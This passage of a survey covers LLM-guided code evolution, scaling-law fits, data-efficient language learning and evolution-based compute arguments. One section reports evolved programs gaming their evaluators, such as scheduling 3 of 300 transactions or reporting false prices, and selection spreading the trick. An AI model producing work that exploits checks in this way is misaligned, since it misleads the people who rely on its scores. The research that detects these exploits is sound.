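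*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to FunSearch that uses the same loop with stronger models. FunSearch improved a single function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve edits whole files of several hundred lines. Its prompts include earlier programs with their scores and test results, and the model replies with replacements for passages of code. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

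Novikov and colleagues report that FunSearch used millions of samples whereas AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, and that larger models help AlphaEvolve but didn't help FunSearch. The models, the prompts and the size of the programs all changed together, so this wasn't a controlled comparison.

### What an informed proposal is worth

Before language models, researchers evolved programs with *genetic programming*, which makes random changes to code and swaps pieces between programs. Most random changes break the program. Romera-Paredes and colleagues explain that designers therefore had to choose the permitted changes by hand for each problem, which took expert knowledge. A language model has learned which changes make sense together from a vast amount of human-written code.

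Suppose an improvement requires one particular sequence of 20 symbols, with 100 possible symbols at each position. Random typing produces it about once in 10^40 attempts. A language model that gives each correct symbol a probability of 50% produces it about once in a million attempts, so the model supplies 113 of the 133 bits needed to specify the sequence. At 80% per symbol, the search needs only about 87 attempts, so a moderately better model reduces the number of trials by a factor of thousands. This calculation exaggerates the model's advantage over genetic programming, which keeps partial successes and doesn't have to find all 20 symbols at once.

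*LLM-SR* (2024) compares the two approaches at finding equations that fit scientific data. The researchers ran the older search methods, including the genetic-programming systems GPlearn and PySR, for more than two million iterations, until they stopped improving. They ran LLM-SR for about 2,500 iterations with four proposed equations in each, or 10,000 proposals. The older methods therefore had about 200 times as many trials, but this isn't the ratio needed for equal accuracy. An iteration of LLM-SR also does more work, since fitting the constants in an equation can take up to 30 seconds.

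The language model also had more information. *LLM-SRBench* (2025) points out that PySR receives only numbers, while methods based on language models can also use descriptions of the variables and knowledge of the field. A description that identifies a variable as the speed of a pendulum rules out most equations before the first trial.

### Circle packing in 150 trials

Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, added three devices that save trials:

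- When ShinkaEvolve chooses a program to improve, it favours high scores but also programs with few offspring. It picks a program with four offspring a fifth as often as an equally good one with none.
- Before testing a new program, it measures how similar the code is to programs already in the archive. If the similarity is above a threshold such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful, and ShinkaEvolve discards near-copies. This saves the test but not the cost of writing the copy.
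- It divides the writing among several language models. It gives more of the work to those whose proposals have improved most on their parent programs, while still trying the others from time to time.

ShinkaEvolve took fewer than 150 trials to beat AlphaEvolve's result on the problem of placing 26 circles in a unit square without overlaps so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The margins on this problem are tiny. When Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran ShinkaEvolve themselves in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, it reached a sum of 2.63598, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.63586.

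Part of the efficiency came from the prompt, which included the best known value, advice to place circles at the corners and edges, and the name of a suitable optimisation routine. Gideoni and colleagues got the published result in all three runs with this prompt, and in one of three with a prompt that contained little expert knowledge. Six runs are too few to measure the effect, but they show that a count of 150 trials leaves out information people supplied beforehand.

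The count also leaves out the search inside each trial. The winning program arranges the circles in a spiral, then improves their positions with a gradient-based method and many random adjustments. Each of the about 150 programs that ShinkaEvolve tested could itself try a large number of packings.

### Ten dollars and three hours

In *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models*, Pirazzini and Lange (2026) used ShinkaEvolve to find faster least-squares programs for particular kinds of data. Least squares means fitting a formula to data so that the sum of the squared errors is as small as possible. Each search ran for 200 generations and cost about $10 in model fees, and the tasks in a typical group took about three hours each.

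In most of the tests, each trial required solving 120 least-squares problems. The evaluator ran the new program and the starting program on 20 sets of data, three times each, because running times vary with whatever else the computer is doing. On large sets of particle-physics data, the best program took 20.7 seconds, compared with 41.4 for the fastest established method. A user would have to solve between 500 and 70,000 problems to save as much time as the search took.

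*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) cites a FunSearch result that took two million programs and $800 to $1,400 of computing. Each program cost at most 0.07 cents, compared with about 5 cents in the least-squares search. The problems differ, so the comparison is rough, but the least-squares search used one ten-thousandth as many trials and cost about one hundredth as much.

Pirazzini and Lange also tested whether evolution was necessary. They arranged 200 proposals as one long run, two runs of 100, five of 40 or ten of 20, and compared these with 200 independent proposals. On one task, the program from the long run was 1.16 times as fast as the best independent proposal, and dividing the proposals into shorter runs made little difference. On another, it was 1.15 times as fast, but two runs of 100 did worse than the independent proposals. Luck in individual runs may therefore matter about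 as much as the method.

The prompt mattered more than either. When the model received only a basic starting program and less context, none of its 200 independent proposals improved on that program for either task.

### How well sampling does without evolution

Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, giving each method a budget of $20 per problem. One of the simpler methods asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other works in rounds and shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of their scores. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling in rounds did so on six. Both took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they are easier to run in parallel.

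The comparison included only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the exact counts could easily change. It also doesn't show that low-budget methods can replace every large search. On an 11-dimensional sphere-packing problem, all three methods scored between 402 and 438, far below AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance.

Changing the problem's formulation helped more than changing the search method. For one problem, where lower values are better, AlphaEvolve and all three methods improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget, a gain almost 20 times as large as the earlier one.

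Smith went further in removing parts of a search. He had built a system in which a model states a hypothesis, predicts the result, writes code, tests it and explains any difference from the prediction. The system produced a good program for finding patterns in DNA. He then preregistered a test of ten versions of the loop against independent samples from the same model. Seven of the ten failed to beat the samples, and the full system scored below them while using seven to eight times as many tokens. The most successful version showed the model only the problem, the required format and its last attempt. Building on earlier work helped in that version, but the elaborate reasoning steps added around it did not.

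### Counting tokens instead of proposals

Most comparisons give each method the same number of proposals, although some proposals use many more tokens than others. An evolutionary prompt contains the current program and part of the archive, both of which grow during the search, while an independent sample needs only the task description. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured the difference in 600 recorded runs of 200 rounds each, with 40 runs for each combination of five tasks and three evolutionary methods. An evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens and an independent sample 4,000 to 6,000, so the same number of tokens allowed nearly six times as many independent samples.

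The table shows how far the best evolved program was ahead of the best independent sample. The ranges cover the three evolutionary methods. The first two results columns are for GPT-5 mini, and the last is for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the two mathematical tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the others.

| Task | Equal proposals | Equal tokens | Equal tokens, other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading points in a triangle (Heilbronn problem) | 31 to 33% | 23 to 28% | 17 to 26% |
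| Packing circles in a square | 2 to 4% | 1 to 4% | 1 to 7% |
| Sending data between cloud regions (Cloudcast) | 2 to 6% | −1 to 5% | 53 to 59% |
| Scheduling database transactions | 3 to 4% | 2 to 4% | 15 to 25% |
| Placing language models on processors (PRISM) | 0% | 0% | 6 to 15% |

With the same number of tokens, evolution with GPT-5 mini led by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. The three exceptions were all on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues conclude that evolution's usual margin is often an accounting artefact. But with the same number of proposals, the lead was already 5% or less in 11 of the 15, so counting tokens instead added only one combination. The choice of task and the choice of model both made a much bigger difference. With Gemini, evolution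 led by 30% on average.

Drawing six times as many samples made so little difference because the best of N samples improves very slowly as N grows. The last doubling of the sample count raised the best score by 0% to 3.6%, depending on the task. Evolution was still improving when the comparison stopped, so a larger budget would probably have widened its lead.

A small lead in score can also correspond to a large number of trials. In circle packing, 1% of the score is about 0.026, more than 200 times the margin by which ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve. Doubling the samples in that task did not measurably improve the score, so independent sampling might need very many more trials to close even a 1% gap.

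The number of proposals or model calls is not a reliable measure of cost. *TurboEvolve* (2026) compares two evolutionary systems on circle packing, using the same model and the same number of tested programs. One made 800 calls and cost $22.51, while the other made about 210 calls, cost $1.12 and scored slightly higher. Some newer work, such as *AgenticEvolve* (2026), reports results against both the number of evaluations and the cost of the model.

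### Programs that cheat the evaluator

The largest apparent success in the 600 runs was a program that scored five times as high as independent sampling on transaction scheduling. It had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, which the evaluator missed because it checked that no transaction appeared twice but not that all of them appeared. When Oved and colleagues credited each run only with programs that scheduled all the transactions, the lead over independent sampling fell from 406% to 2%.

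Once one program exploits such a flaw, selection spreads the exploit. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same trick, and more than a third of all candidates had the same score. In Cloudcast, some programs reported false prices for their own data transfers, and one of them set the top score for its method. Oved and colleagues found no cheating on the two mathematical tasks, where the evaluator checks the finished construction directly.

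Running more searches makes it more likely that one of them finds a flaw. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), an earlier analysis with the same tasks and methods, reports that 2 of 40 runs of one method found the most extreme scheduling trick. One of those runs picked at random would have had a 5% chance of containing the trick, and a random ten would have had a 44% chance. If any of the ten had found it, a researcher who kept only the best-scoring program would have selected the one that cheated.

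Noisy tests cause a milder form of the same problem. Gideoni and colleagues used several search methods to design procedures for answering competition mathematics questions, and scored each design on three passes through the questions. All the methods selected designs that did worse on new questions than a simple majority vote. When the researchers repeated the tests ten times, the scores of the selected designs fell, so luck had contributed to their selection.

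### Where repeated prompting stalls

In some experiments, evolution clearly keeps finding better programs after independent prompting has stopped finding them. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, searched for programs that divide a mobile-phone cell's capacity among several services. The services' signals fade at different times, and there is never enough capacity to meet every target, so the program has to select which targets to give up.

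Each method ran ten times with 64 proposals per run, all written by Claude Haiku 4.5. Evolution began with 16 independent programs, then made 12 rounds of four changes to the best ones. The resulting programs were scored on new signal patterns, on a scale where 0% is a simple fixed rule and 100% is a program that always knows the current signal. Independent prompting averaged 16.3% and gained little after the first few proposals. Evolution averaged 32.1% from scratch and 51.0% when it started from the simple rule. A rule written by the researchers scored 58.9%, and evolution that started from that rule reached 64.9%.

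Runs varied so much that the gap between prompting and evolution from scratch is only about twice its standard error. The researchers also measured the budget in proposals rather than tokens, so prompting used fewer tokens. But prompting had nearly stopped improving, so extra samples might not have helped much.

The starting program's score was a poor predictor of the score it reached after evolution. A 40-line program that began at 0.204 on the researchers' fitness scale reached 0.564 on average, while a 134-line program that began at 0.297 reached 0.394. The longer program may have been harder to change without breaking something, although the two also differed in other ways.

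Evolution also missed at least one easy improvement. The researchers read one of the evolved programs and noticed that it overestimated the capacity of a good signal fivefold. Changing one number, from 11.8 to 2.19, raised the program's fitness from 0.32 to 0.73. That was higher than the average result of any of the searches, including one that started from an evolved program. The model had received the program's code and summary statistics about its performance, but nothing that directly showed which number was wrong.

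### Choosing between width and depth

The 600 runs give some guidance on how to divide a fixed number of proposals between independent runs and successive rounds. On Cloudcast, with about 800 proposals, all three evolutionary methods did best with five to seven runs of 114 to 162 rounds each. Runs of this length gave the search time to build on its successes, and having several protected it against one unlucky start. For one method, the expected best score was 53% higher with 40 full runs than with one, but this took 40 times as many proposals.

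Other results in *Evolution or Illusion?* are less informative than they look. On PRISM, with the same budget, one method did best with four runs of 196 rounds and another with 36 runs of 22 rounds. But for both methods, going from one run to 40 changed the score by less than 0.1%, so the choice hardly mattered. On transaction scheduling, one method appeared to gain nothing after 40 rounds, but that analysis still counted the cheating programs, which appeared early and left no room for honest improvement.

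Depth helps when the model can't write a good program in one attempt but can keep improving the one it has, as seems to be the case with the Heilbronn problem. If a fresh proposal is already nearly as good as an evolved one, independent samples take less compute and can all run at once. Extra runs are useful when results vary a lot from run to run. The Cloudcast results show that all of this depends on the model as well as the task, and Oved and colleagues say that nobody can yet predict the best way to divide the trials without trying several.

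### The cost of testing

Better proposals reduce the number of tests but don't make each test faster. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) worked on a problem where tests are very fast. They looked for the most ones a grid of zeros and ones can hold without any three rows and three columns crossing only at ones. A 12-by-22 grid has 338,800 combinations of three rows and three columns, which a computer can check almost at once. A hundred rounds took about ten minutes. They determined three previously unknown values and found lower limits for 41 others, at a cost of $15 to $30 per grid size.

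At the other extreme, Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 hours of computing to test each new program, because AlphaEvolve needs so few programs. A thousand trials would then take 100,000 hours of computing, whereas two million would take 200 million. Each round has to wait for the previous one to finish, so if one processor runs each test, 200 rounds take more than two years, no matter how many candidates are tested in parallel. If 100 processors can share each test, the same search takes about eight days.

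AlphaEvolve can also give every program a short test first and run the full test only on the promising ones. If the full test takes 100 hours and a one-hour test eliminates 90 of 100 programs, the total falls from 10,000 hours to 1,100. This works only if the short test predicts the results of the full one well, and it doesn't shorten the wait for the programs that pass. Novikov and colleagues exclude problems that need experiments by hand, because AlphaEvolve depends on automatic scores. A language model can still suggest what to try on such problems, but each round takes as long as the experiment.

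## Training data, compute and the comparison with human learning

A language model can propose useful programs because it was pretrained on trillions of words. A child learns to talk from fewer than 100 million. In one careful test, better training methods cut the data a model needed about fivefold, which closes only a small part of the gap. A popular explanation for the gap is that evolution did much of the child's learning in advance, though whatever evolution supplied must be compact, because the human genome is far too small to hold a trained network.

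### A floor and two shrinking terms

A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. The best-known form dates from 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term falls as the model grows, and the third falls as the amount of data grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if a model is too small for its data, more text mostly repeats patterns it can't fully represent. If there is too little data, extra parameters stay undertrained.

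Hoffmann and colleagues then built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Two years later, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original runs from a published chart, reading each run's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. They fitted the same formula to these runs and got different numbers. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refitted 217 of the smaller runs and got different numbers again.

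| Fit | Floor, E | Data exponent, β | Increase in data that halves the data term | Data term at 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 1.69 | 0.285 | 11.4 times | 0.142 |
| Re-estimate, 2024 | 1.82 | 0.366 | 6.7 times | 0.075 |
| Refit, 2026 | 1.91 | 0.459 | 4.5 times | 0.038 |

The data term halves when D^β doubles, which means D must grow by a factor of 2^(1/β). The estimate of that factor has fallen from 11.4 to 4.5, although the experiments are the same. A higher floor leaves less loss for the other terms to explain, and that loss has to shrink faster, with a larger exponent, to fit the same runs. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving out the floor altogether can make exponents look less than half their true size. The last figure in the table is a long extrapolation, since Chinchilla used several hundred times as much compute as any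 run in the 2026 refit.

The 2022 numbers were off mainly because the fitting program stopped before it had found the best fit. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which starts from a grid of 4,500 combinations of the five unknown numbers, improves each one, and keeps the best result. The original program averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, and the smaller values made it stop too early. This also produced implausibly narrow error margins. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that margins so narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

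The correction changed the recommended split of compute between parameters and data. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the best split is where 1% more parameters and 1% more data would lower the loss equally, which happens when α times the size term equals β times the data term. For Chinchilla, the 2024 fit gives nearly equal values, 0.0283 and 0.0275. The 2022 fit gives 0.029 and 0.041, which wrongly implies that Chinchilla should have been trained on far more data, about 70 tokens per parameter.

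All three fits assume that size and data act separately, so doubling the data should lower the loss by the same amount in a small model and a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that larger models gain more from it. They raised the sum of the two terms to a power k:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

The Skaling formula was tested on two sets of training runs by fitting it to the smaller runs and predicting the larger ones. On the team's own set, the average error for the three largest runs fell from 5.2% with the Chinchilla formula to 0.7%. On Farseer, a set of 404 runs that another team published in 2025, the error for the largest runs barely changed, from 2.5% to 2.3%, although predictions for moderately larger models or datasets clearly improved. Farseer's own, more elaborate formula did about as well on those largest runs but worse elsewhere. The choice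 of formula matters in practice because the Chinchilla and Skaling estimates of the best ratio of tokens to parameters differ by a factor of 100 at the compute of today's largest models.

Nobody has a complete theory of why the loss follows these curves. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) offers a partial one. The next token becomes easier to predict as a reader takes in more of the preceding text, and the remaining uncertainty shrinks as n^(−γ), where n is the number of preceding tokens. But the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance, as n^(−β), where β now describes the text and not the scaling law. Detecting a link of strength c takes about 1/c² examples, so a model needs about n^(2β) tokens of training data before it can use context of length n. With D tokens it can use context up to about D^(1/(2β)), and its excess loss falls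 as

D^(−γ/(2β)).

Both exponents can be measured from the text alone. Small transformers trained on Wikipedia articles followed the predicted curve. But *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports equally good power laws for models that predict random walks, so the curves don't depend on anything specific to language.

### Why a smooth loss doesn't show when a skill appears

The loss is an average over all tokens, and a single skill may affect very few of them. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it reduces the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0.5. The average loss then falls by 0.00045, which is too little to notice on any scaling curve.

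Many tests also require several correct steps in a row. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. Steady progress on each step therefore looks like a sudden jump on the whole task. To predict the jump from a scaling law, someone would already have to know how many steps the task has and how the success rate on each step improves as the loss falls.

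Small language models can improve unevenly as they train. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, tested models repeatedly during training. The models steadily got better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Scores on a test of forming the past tense of invented verbs stayed flat for the first 10 to 50 million words, then rose. Scores on a test of tracking which objects are in which box started high, dropped and rose again. The paper also cites research showing that the circuits a model needs to learn from examples in its prompt develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The loss fits a smooth curve throughout and can't be used to predict these changes.

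### A child's 100 million words

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller et al., 2025) reports that children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. A child who hears 21,000 words a day reaches 100 million at age 13. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) reports that current models train on trillions of words. Developers seldom publish exact figures for their best models, but if GPT-4 trained on 10 trillion tokens, as Toby Ord estimates, that is about 7.5 trillion words, or 75,000 times the child's total.

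Children learn from more than words. A child sees a dog while hearing the word, reaches for a cup and finds out whether it is full, and gets answers to questions. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, points out that few of these experiences come with labels. One image-recognition system of the time had learned from more than 10 million labelled examples. A child asking one question a second would need almost four months without sleep to get as many answers. Children receive much more unlabelled input through their senses, which word counts leave out.

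The comparison also ignores that the model learns a wider range of skills, such as writing programs, translating between dozens of languages and answering questions about tax law, which a 13-year-old isn't expected to combine. Some of the extra trillions of words go toward teaching that wider range, so the gap in the data needed for the skills they share may be much smaller than 75,000-fold.

Attempts to give small models pictures and feedback have so far been disappointing. The BabyLM Challenge is an annual competition to train the best language model on at most 100 million words. In 2024, no entry that learned from both text and images beat the organisers' own models, and the only such entry in 2025 did worse than the organisers' models. Another part of the 2025 competition let a larger model correct or grade the small model's writing. The winner of that part scored 54.4 on language tasks,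 compared with 63.0 for the organisers' best text-only model. These results may reflect the methods more than the value of sight and feedback. For example, the organisers supplied images in a preprocessed form, which may have held the models back.

### How far 100 million words go

The competition gives the best available measure of how much a model can learn from the number of words a child encounters. Charpentier and colleagues report that some of the small models roughly matched a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, a test of whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in each of many pairs. The small models still lagged behind on tasks that require understanding a text. A paper at the accompanying workshop found that models trained on 100 million words are much worse than children at understanding what a speaker implies.

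Progress from year to year has been slow. The organisers' baseline for 2025 was the previous year's winning design, GPT-BERT, which learns both by predicting the next word and by filling in missing words. With 100 million words of training text, the best GPT-BERT scored 63.0 on language tasks and the winning entry scored 58.4. With 10 million words, the best GPT-BERT scored 57.3 and the winning entry scored 58.3. Ten times as much text therefore raised GPT-BERT's score by about six points, while a year of new ideas added at most one. More compute didn't reliably help the text-only entries, though a new rule limiting most models to ten passes through their data may have reduced its benefit.

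The 2026 call for papers, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, keeps the limit of 100 million words and adds a multilingual track. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best English score in that track on BLiMP, a test of grammar, was 80.75% on 6 May 2026, compared with 50% for guessing. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes an entry in the English-only track that beat a simple GPT-2 model on eight of nine tests. It also scored 59.5% on EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about the world, where guessing gives about 50%. That was the highest EWoK score of any entry at the time. Current methods can therefore learn a good deal of grammar from 100 million words, but very little basic knowledge about the world.

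Researchers can get more from the same data if they don't limit compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates how low the loss can go with a fixed 200 million tokens. The researchers combined many passes through the text, stronger penalties against memorising it, larger models, and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. Extrapolating to unlimited compute, they estimated that a standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to reach the same loss. That increase in data would cut the data term of the loss by 45%, using the exponent from the 2024 Chinchilla fit.

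A single model trained to imitate the group kept 83% of the benefit of averaging at an eighth of the size, which makes it small enough to use. When applied to further training on mathematical text, the researchers' methods matched ordinary training with 17.5 times less data. The researchers measured the fivefold saving at 200 million tokens, and their curves predict that it persists with larger datasets. Even if it does, it would only reduce a 10,000-fold gap to 2,000-fold.

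### What fits into a genome

Humans may learn efficiently because evolution did much of the searching beforehand. The argument for this starts from the abilities of newborn animals. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig their own species' burrows. Zador argues that such abilities come from evolution and not from a powerful, undiscovered learning method. He describes two nested searches. The outer one is natural selection, which acts on genomes over generations, and the inner one is learning, which changes a brain within one life.

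The genome limits how much the outer search can pass on, a limit Zador calls the *genomic bottleneck*. He estimates that the human brain has about 10^11 neurons with more than 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 in all. Naming the target of one connection takes log₂ 10^11, or 37 bits, so a full wiring diagram would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits. The genome can hold at most about 6 × 10^9 bits, which is too few by a factor of about 600,000 even if every letter of DNA described the brain. The genome of a worm with 302 neurons could list every connection many times over, but for large brains the genome must instead contain rules for growing the wiring.

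Compact rules can still encode a specific skill. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a network of about 600,000 parameters that recognises handwritten digits. A second, much smaller network served as the genome. It calculated the strength of the connection between any two neurons from their labels. The researchers trained the large network for a few steps, trained the small one to reproduce its connections, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated the cycle.

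With about 2,000 parameters in the small network, a 322-fold compression, the rebuilt network recognised 94% of new digits before any training of its own, compared with about 98% after full training. At 1,038-fold compression, it still recognised 79% before training. Shuffling the connection strengths reduced accuracy to the 10% expected from guessing, which shows that the small network had stored a pattern of wiring. The shuffled network still learned much faster than an ordinary random one, which suggests that a good range of starting values helps on its own.

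Zador expects a bottleneck to favour general rules that also work on new problems, but the evidence is mixed. When Shuvaev and colleagues used the compressed digit network as a starting point for recognising clothes, it learned slightly more slowly than a random network. On more complex image tasks, compression did help with new problems. They ran both searches with gradient descent, so the experiment shows what a small genome can hold but not how many generations selection would need to find it.

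A small amount of inherited information could greatly reduce the data a child needs to learn a language. Suppose a language has 5,000 verbs, and a learner has to discover for each one whether its object comes before or after it. A learner born with the assumption that all verbs follow the same order needs only one clear sentence to learn that order, and the assumption takes very little space in a genome.

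Evolution can't have had long to shape human language in particular. Modern humans appeared roughly 300,000 years ago, or about 12,000 generations. Even at 600 bits per generation, the ceiling that Hledík and colleagues calculated for a hypothetical population, selection would have added less than a megabyte of information to the genome in that time. Zador infers that language and reasoning may be fairly easy to add to a brain that already works well. If so, most of the inherited advantage would be much older than language and shared with other mammals.

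### Twenty switches

Learning during an organism's life can also change how fast evolution works. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, showed this by simulating organisms whose brains have 20 switches. Only one of the 2^20 (1,048,576) combinations of switch settings is of any use, so without learning, selection can't favor organisms that are close to it over those that are far from it.

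Turney, in *How to Shift Bias*, gives the full set-up. Each of 1,000 organisms has 20 genes. A gene can set its switch correctly, set it incorrectly or leave it open to learning. In the first generation, these three kinds have probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%. During its life, each organism makes up to 1,000 random guesses at the settings of its open switches, and stops if it finds the right combination. If it succeeds after i guesses, its fitness is

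F = 1 + 19 × (1,000 − i)/1,000.

An organism born with all 20 switches correct has a fitness of 20, and one that never gets them all correct has a fitness of 1. An organism's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness. Each child mixes the genes of two parents but inherits nothing they learned.

The simulation ran for 50 generations, or 50,000 organisms. If every gene were fixed at random, that many organisms would have only about a 5% chance of including the right combination. With learning, an organism only needs to have no wrong genes. The probability of this is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, so about three of the first 1,000 organisms qualify. They have 13 open switches on average, and each organism has about an 18% chance of finding the right combination within 1,000 guesses. A success is therefore likely within the first few generations.

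After that, selection can favor gradual improvements. An organism that succeeds on its 500th guess has a fitness of 10.5 and becomes a parent about ten times as often as one that fails. Replacing an open switch with a correct gene halves the expected number of guesses, which raises fitness further. In Hinton and Nowlan's run, wrong genes soon disappeared. By generation 50, about 55% of genes were correct and 45% were still open, and average fitness was about 11.6. Without learning, average fitness would have stayed close to 1.

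The search didn't reduce the total number of trials. Fifty thousand organisms with up to 1,000 guesses each could make 50 million guesses, whereas blind guessing finds one combination in 2^20 after about a million. The search saved time and energy by replacing whole lives with guesses, which take far less of both. Hinton and Nowlan estimated that in searches like this one, each guess can be almost as useful to evolution as a whole new organism. They also note that the organism must be able to recognise the right combination, and evolution has to supply that ability first.

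The original run showed that selection favours learning, but not that learned behaviour becomes innate. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, therefore ran the simulation until all the organisms were identical. In 16.7% of runs, all 20 genes became correct, which made the behaviour fully innate. They estimated that the chance of this without learning was about one in 11 million. Learning made the outcome far more likely, but the successful runs still took 2,026 generations on average, or about two million organisms.

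Too much learning also weakens selection for better genes. An organism with five open switches needs only about 32 guesses and has a fitness of 19.4, almost as high as one born with everything correct. Fontanari and Santos found that, with 20 genes, a complete instinct was most likely to evolve with about 256 guesses per life rather than 1,000. In *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, Keesing and Stork (1990) had also found that genes evolved fastest with an intermediate amount of learning, in networks that recognise patterns.

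The simulation's weak point is its fitness landscape. Hinton and Nowlan chose a target that gives no partial credit, and they concede that their effect is of little interest if real landscapes slope towards good designs without help from learning. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (2014), a critical re-examination, stresses how much the result depends on the fitness formula, which rewards organisms for being near the target. The simulation shows that evolution and learning can work together, but not how much they did so in the evolution of the brain.

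### Which search does pretraining resemble?

One way to apply this picture to AI is to treat pretraining as the counterpart of evolution, and learning from a prompt or a short round of further training as the counterpart of learning within a lifetime. Zador suggests that the usual training of networks could equally be called "supervised evolution". On this view, a child should be compared with a model that has already finished pretraining, and the trillions of words the model was trained on correspond to the experience of the child's ancestors. If this is right, a pretrained model should pick up new skills from little data, as the model that improved at school mathematics by adjusting 13 numbers did. A network that starts from random parameters, however good the training method, shouldn't be able to match a child on 100 million words, because it lacks what the child inherited.

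The main difficulty is that a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes, nearly 200 times the most a human genome can hold. Pretraining also gives a model facts about history, medicine and film stars, which no genome contains and which people learn during their lives.

The other way is to treat pretraining as the counterpart of a lifetime's learning, and the choice of the network's architecture, training method and settings as the counterpart of evolution. Turney describes computer systems from the 1990s that divided the work this way, with an evolutionary search choosing a network's connections and backpropagation setting their strengths. Zador's example is the convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detector everywhere in an image because an object looks the same wherever it appears. Designers built that assumption into the wiring,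 so the network doesn't have to learn it from data.

This view fits the size of the genome much better, and it leads to a bolder prediction. If a description of less than a gigabyte is enough to grow a brain that learns language from 100 million words, then some short program should let a machine do the same, and finding it could cut data requirements by a factor of thousands. The BabyLM results slightly support this view, since the best entries changed the architecture or the training objective. But the measured savings are far smaller, and the child's advantage may depend partly on sight and action, which a text-only program can't replace.

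Finding such a program may take many trials, and each trial in this outer search is a whole training run. Natural selection acted on quadrillions of lives, by Zador's count. Researchers can run far fewer trials, though they can reason about each result and test ideas on small models first. Tests on small models are useful only if the improvements they find persist at large scale. Scaling laws can help check this for the loss, but not for individual skills.

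Zador doesn't choose between the two views. He writes that training an artificial network has to do the work of both evolution and learning, because the network starts with so little. If he is right, a model gets from its trillions of words both general structure that an animal inherits and knowledge that a person would learn. Nobody has measured how large each part is. One way to find out would be to compress a pretrained model to the size of a genome, train it on as many words as a child hears, and measure how much of the gap remains.

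## Evolution's computation as a yardstick for AI

If training an artificial network has to repeat part of what evolution did, the computation behind evolution may indicate how much computation AI could require. The best-known estimate, which covers all nervous systems since the first neurons, is about 10^41 FLOP (arithmetic operations). The largest known training run used about a hundred-trillionth of that, yet it produced a model with abilities that no worm or fish has. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of the computation AI needs. It is easier to defend as an upper limit, but only under assumptions that are hard to test.

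### The argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers argued that if a blind process could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to do so too. Moravec compared the situation with flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible long before people built aircraft. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish this general claim about difficulty from a quantitative one, in which computers repeat as much search as evolution did and get a similar result. The quantitative argument has five premises:

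1. Evolution produced human intelligence with a finite amount of computation.
2. We can estimate that amount.
3. Our own search methods would be at least as efficient as natural selection.
4. We can simulate a suitable environment without adding much to the total.
5. The evolution of human intelligence was not a rare accident.

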